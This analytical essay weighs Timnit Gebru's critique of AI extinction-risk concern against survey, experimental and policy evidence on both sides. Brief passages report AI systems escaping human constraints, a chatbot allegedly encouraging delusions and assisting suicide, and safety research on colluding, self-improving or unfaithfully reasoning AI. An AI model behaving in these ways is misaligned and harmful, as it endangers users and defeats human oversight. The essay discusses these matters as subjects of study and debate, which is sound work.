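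Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning publicly of the danger. Mitchell was upset that he hadn't spoken up while he had influence there, particularly after Google forced Gebru out, according to Fortune (2023). When CNN asked him about this, Hinton said that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he stood by that comment but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He said he had kept quiet about Gebru's dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

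Hinton was comparing how bad the outcomes would be, and on that measure he is right, since human extinction is worse than a biased hiring program. But his case depends on how likely an AI takeover is, whereas Gebru can point to people whom biased programs have already hurt.

Bengio has argued that people can work on present and future harms together. The two lists of demands from March 2023 partly support him, because an outside auditor can check the same model for racial bias and dangerous capabilities, and a liability law applies to both kinds of harm. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in a letter asking for three American policies to deal with current and future harms. Bengio's argument is weaker for research funding, because a grant for one kind of project can't also pay for the other.

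### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories for their reasons for signing. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives on five continents.

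Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person admitted not having read the whole letter. These signatories added their names because they thought companies were moving too fast and wanted regulators and the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, hoped the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious.

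The worries they described were often similar to Gebru's. Most mentioned lost jobs, and several talked about misinformation and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators in poor countries. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a technology firm, didn't want the whole world using an AI shaped by "a 20-year-old white and entitled Caucasian guy". A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

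Only about a quarter of the people they contacted contributed, and those who did may have been keener than most to explain that they didn't believe everything they had signed. We therefore can't infer from the study what share of all signatories feared extinction. It does show that longtermism is a poor explanation for many of the signatures. But it also gives the DAIR authors some grounds for their dismay, because people with ordinary worries about jobs and working conditions had signed a public text that gave loss of control far more prominence.

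### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction claim is that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. It soon spread beyond Gebru's circle, and in 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* answers that editorial. Common sense supports its side, since a disaster that would kill everyone is worth some preparation even if it is unlikely, and people insure their houses without neglecting a leaking roof. Researchers can test whether people also prepare for future AI risks without neglecting present ones.

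For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 3,000, half of them British, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's risks.

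Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how much the headlines changed that concern, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
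|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The fall didn't recur in the larger third study, where people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

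This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least straight away. But the participants read five short items, not years of coverage, and they could rate both kinds of risk highly. A legislature with time for only one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to trade one off against the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, counts the experiments against a simple version of the claim about individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. Gebru's complaint in WIRED was mainly about funding, so the experiments don't test it.

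In the weeks after the letter, alarm about the future and work on present rules grew at the same time. Fortune reported in May 2023 that the White House had called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss both near-term and long-term risks, and that European legislators were hurrying to finish their new AI law. This is only a hint about how the warnings affected lawmaking, because ChatGPT's success could explain both trends and nobody knows what the legislators would have done with less talk of extinction. The Decoder found that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, so it failed at its main aim.

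### Is it hype?

Company leaders soon issued their own warnings. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Hinton. Gebru considers such warnings advertising because they imply that the companies' products are very powerful.

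She still holds this view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she contrasts the "faulty, unreliable systems" that companies sell with the "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" ones they advertise. In *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026), an interview for Scientific American, she calls AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy". One of her complaints is that researchers test systems on material from their training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well without learning to solve the problems.

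That can't explain what AI did in mathematics in 2026, because an unsolved problem has no answer to memorise. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI's help, appeared in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), explains that a version of the argument passed computer proof checkers, so readers needn't take Anthropic's word for it. A LessWrong analysis by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

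Criminals have also found the systems useful. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used familiar methods, but faster and more cheaply, and the agency thought good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

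The charge that these warnings exaggerate what AI can do is therefore out of date. Gebru and her co-authors could reasonably call "human-competitive intelligence" imaginary in 2023, but in 2026 AI was outdoing human experts at some of the hardest intellectual work there is. Gebru can still say that the systems make mistakes and that companies exaggerate, but neither point shows that the systems are weak.

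The strength of these systems doesn't show that they will kill everyone, either. To do that, a system would also have to pursue something its makers didn't intend, gain the means to do enormous damage, and do it before anyone could stop it. A mathematical proof isn't evidence for any of these steps. The cyberattacks are more relevant because they did real damage, but people chose the targets, and ordinary defences mostly work. The proofs and attacks do remove one reason for dismissing the danger, the belief that AI would never be capable enough to matter.

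Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, also criticised the pause letter in 2023, calling it misleading and saying that it ignored the real risks. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results someone can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Gebru could adopt most of this and keep her concern for workers and her suspicion of the companies, but she would have to stop resting her case on the claim that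 the technology doesn't work.

### Who writes the rules?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) names Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google among those present. Two days later Gebru told Goodman's programme that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that the companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. In her view they talk about superintelligence and lobby for "self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

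The agreement fits her description well. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had already argued for public oversight in September. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the agreement lets the companies decide how much oversight they will have. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that investors and founders at an industry gathering in San Francisco were delighted with the government's hands-off approach.

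The same government had been much less obliging that summer. Fortune (2026) described two months in which the government restricted new models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials had asked staff at the federal AI safety centre, supposedly an independent part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to the White House. That is evidence of political influence over a regulator, but not of influence by companies.

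It is also doubtful that warnings of extinction won the companies their light treatment. A government that believed the warnings would be unlikely to settle for voluntary standards. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and the governor vetoed it. Gebru is right that large companies resist binding rules, but in this case they were resisting people who feared a catastrophe.

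The companies haven't escaped existing law either. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, about two weeks after the White House ceremony, and Florida had sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) summarises their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Gebru wants people to talk about present harms and existing laws like these, and the states didn't need a new AI regulator to bring the cases. If they win, she will have been right about the law, and if the White House agreement was the companies' attempt to avoid it, that attempt will have failed.

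## Does the make-up of the field explain which risks count?

When Gebru counted the Black people she could see at a conference in 2016, nobody had much better data. Researchers have since surveyed effective altruists, AI researchers and the public in some detail. We can learn from these surveys who works in these fields and how far different groups disagree about AI, but not how likely extinction is.

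### Who is in the field

AI safety has no membership list, and the best-documented group close to it is effective altruism. In the movement's 2024 survey, which 2,078 people answered, 68.8 per cent of respondents were men and 26.3 per cent were women. Women's share has stayed between 22 and 30 per cent for a decade. Three-quarters of respondents were white, down from 83 per cent in 2018, and about a tenth were Asian. Nearly 30 per cent had attended one of the world's 25 top-ranked universities.

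If men and women in the movement are equally likely to be white, about half of the respondents were white men, so Gebru's phrase "overwhelmingly white male" is too strong. It fits the people with the money better, since all seven billionaires she named in WIRED are men, and a survey counts a billionaire and a student equally. Men in the survey were also more likely than women to be pursuing research or earning money to give away, so the people who do and fund AI safety research are probably more male than the movement as a whole.

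AI research in general is at least as lopsided. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 81 per cent were men and 18 per cent women. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. About one respondent in six worked in a low- or middle-income country, mostly in China or India. The figures are rough because the survey was in English and fewer than one in twelve people responded.

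The data on race are weaker. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, found through 21 conferences on subjects from engineering to ethics. Too few Black or Hispanic experts replied for the researchers to report their answers separately. Gebru is right that women and Black people are scarce, but this is true throughout AI, including among people with no interest in extinction risk.

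### How much the make-up can explain

A field's make-up can affect its priorities only to the extent that the groups within it disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B put a certain risk first. In a field that is 80 per cent A, 56 per cent of people will put that risk first (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40), compared with 50 per cent in an evenly mixed field. In this example, a very unbalanced field and a wide disagreement between the groups produce a difference of only six points.

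The surveys provide real answers for the same calculation. The last column of the table averages the men's and women's figures to show what the result would be if the field were half men and half women and nobody changed their mind.

| Answer | Men | Women | All respondents | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers worldwide who worry most about bias | 4% | 8% | 4.5% | 6% |
| American AI experts who expect AI to be good for the country | 63% | 36% | 56% | about 50% |

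The make-up of the field matters. If it had as many women as men, about a third more researchers would name bias as their main worry, though bias would still be a minority concern. Optimists would no longer be a clear majority of the American experts. Employers matter too. McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private firms.

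Concern about extinction is harder to explain by the make-up of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their respondents what worried them most about AI, and only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want. Malicious use, ordinary misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were all more common answers. If being a man in a technical field led people to fear extinction, a group that was 81 per cent male should have mentioned it far more often. Beliefs about AGI made more difference. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't.

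Respondents could give only one worry, so a researcher who answered "misinformation" may also fear extinction. The survey also closed in July 2024, and some researchers have surely changed their minds since AI began solving famous problems in mathematics. But neither limitation is evidence that men are more likely than women to fear extinction.

### What the public fears

AI researchers are an unusual group, so the field's critics often appeal to public opinion instead. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what AI would do to society over the next 20 years. The table leaves out people who expected equal amounts of good and harm.

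| Group | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22% | 36% | 12% |
| Women | 11% | 43% | 15% |
| White | 15% | 43% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 36% | 18% |
| Black | 15% | 35% | 18% |
| Asian | 30% | 24% | 8% |

The difference between men and women is what Gebru would expect, but the racial differences aren't. White Americans were the most pessimistic about AI, so recruiting more Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans wouldn't by itself make the field more suspicious of it. Black and Hispanic respondents were also more often unsure, which may explain part of the gap between them and White respondents.

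The table doesn't show which groups fear extinction or an AI takeover, because someone who expects AI to be bad for society may be thinking of lost jobs or fake videos.

The gap between experts and the public is much larger than any gap in the table. McClain and colleagues found that 51 per cent of American adults, but only 15 per cent of the experts, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. On job loss, 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of the experts were highly concerned, while on biased decisions by AI, 55 per cent of both groups were. A field that thought like the American public would therefore spend more time on jobs, but not obviously on bias, the subject for which Gebru became known.

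The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

Yet fear of extinction has spread well beyond Silicon Valley. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language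 on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

A year earlier, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The signatories included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Few of them have much in common with a student effective altruist at Stanford. Together with the party journal, they are good evidence that the worry is not peculiar to Silicon Valley. But a prince and a party journal are also close to power, so these examples do little to rebut the charge that the worry belongs to elites.

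### How the field recruits

The arithmetic above assumes that a field takes a random sample of each group, which no field does. People who fear extinction go into AI safety because of that fear. The members of a field that selects for a belief will hold that belief whatever the mix of men and women, so recruiting more widely through the same channels may change the field's demographics more than its members' opinions.

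Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe those channels in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four places where its members form and pass on their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their example, an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. By then the community has influenced most of the student's big decisions.

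This explains the field's priorities more convincingly than sex or race does. It also explains how ideas from the movements that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL could reach people who never joined one. But Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community in depth, not its rivals, so they can't show that it is unusually closed. AI ethics has its own conferences, reading lists and foundations, and a student could drift into it in much the same way. The criticism also appears in publications that follow AI safety closely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage.

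Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the safety and ethics camps work together. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Only 9.5 per cent of the remaining 6,442 papers used terms from both lists. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships were within one camp.

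The divide is less clean than that headline figure suggests, since just over half of those 4,564 authors had used both kinds of term somewhere in their work. Roytburg and Miller could also connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers in five steps, from co-author to co-author. When they shuffled the labels at random, the share was 21.5 per cent, a real but modest difference. They stress that the links between the camps depend on a few well-connected people, since the top 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between them. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that dependence comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

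### What the field writes about

Published papers should show whether AI safety researchers are concerned only with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from eleven influential works. After screening them all, they sorted the remaining 383 into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine would let people correct it and what it might do if it could rewrite its own code.

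Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as the work that keeps aircraft safe. But their search would have included papers by engineers who have never heard of longtermism, and it left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community rather than a literature, so the two descriptions can both be accurate. Gebru's criticism applies to that community, but it would be unfair to most of the people who wrote the 383 papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied.

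A later comparison is more useful for deciding which risks count. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, set 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences beside 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of safety organisations and individual researchers. One of the two read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories. Both fields wrote about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable tests, weak governance and malicious use. But some subjects appeared almost entirely on one side:

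| Mostly in ethics papers | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|
| People with no way to challenge an automated decision | AI systems that improve themselves |
| Software that manages workers | AI systems that collude with one another |
| Data collected without consent | Outsiders who tamper with the reward signals an AI system learns from |
| Unequal effects on climate and environment | AI systems whose written reasoning is unfaithful |

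Most of the left-hand column describes what companies or governments do to people, and most of the right-hand column describes what machines might do by themselves. Gebru has criticized that difference for years, but it may be shrinking. The language of the two sets of papers has become more alike, mainly because the language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers, although researchers' use of the same AI writing tools may explain part of the change.

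### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Even if Gebru were right about everything so far, and people feared extinction only because of the influence of those around them, they could still be right to fear it. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An umbrella seller's interest in a sale is a reason to check his claim that it is raining, but it doesn't make the claim false. Whether a powerful AI system would escape human control depends on how such systems work, regardless of the backgrounds of safety researchers.

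Where a belief came from does matter when we rely on somebody's word. Most people can't judge the technical arguments about loss of control, so they ask what the experts think. If those experts entered the field because they already feared extinction, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who thought the danger negligible went to work on something else. The same is true of AI ethics researchers who say bias is the real problem. In both cases the remedy is to look at the arguments, or to ask people who had no prior reason to choose a side.

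Gebru can accept all of this, because her best point is about which questions researchers ask, and questions aren't true or false. A question gets studied only if somebody thinks of it, considers it worth a year's work and finds the money. In *Gender Shades*, her own example, two Black women counted errors that the companies could have counted themselves. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of the AI community, cites research that links unrepresentative workforces to poorer services and to models that capture fewer points of view.

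The theory behind the claim comes from the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argued in 1991 that people's position in society affects what they notice and choose to study. O'Donovan and colleagues drew on her work when they predicted that marginalised researchers would have different priorities, and the higher share of women who worried about bias fits that prediction. Harding's idea doesn't require women to be better at judging the answers, since a man can check the error rates in *Gender Shades* as well as anyone once somebody has collected them.

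Three-quarters of the experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed thought that AI's designers took men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, but only 44 per cent said the same about women's. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey thought the technology industry had too much influence over what AI researchers study.

The way AI safety is defined can itself settle which questions count. *What Is AI Safety?* (Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition, under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, *Gender Shades* is AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations actually talk about their work. This matters because a foundation that funds "AI safety" may turn down a study of biased software without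 deciding that bias is unimportant.

This reply is limited, though, because it gives funders a reason to support any neglected question, whichever group neglects it. Since only 3.4 per cent of AI researchers put existential risk first, a safety researcher can fairly say that the wider field neglects extinction and that an unusual community was needed to take it seriously. Gebru's argument supports having a wider range of people choose what to study, but it doesn't give them a reason to drop existential risk.

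Journalists also choose which questions get asked. In May 2023, the month Geoffrey Hinton began his warnings, a group of women and non-binary technology experts from the "global majority" published an open letter to the news media. The term covers the Black, Asian, Latin American and other peoples who make up most of humanity. The signatories wanted reporters to consult a wider range of experts when writing about AI.

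A letter doesn't measure who appeared in the news, and reporters had an obvious reason to call someone as eminent as Hinton. But if they always call the most famous people, they will mostly hear from those who rose to the top of AI when the field was even more closed than it is now. O'Donovan and colleagues' results suggest that readers were still getting an unrepresentative picture a year later, since extinction was prominent in the press but few researchers named it as their greatest worry. An editor could correct that by calling more people, without deciding whether Hinton is right.
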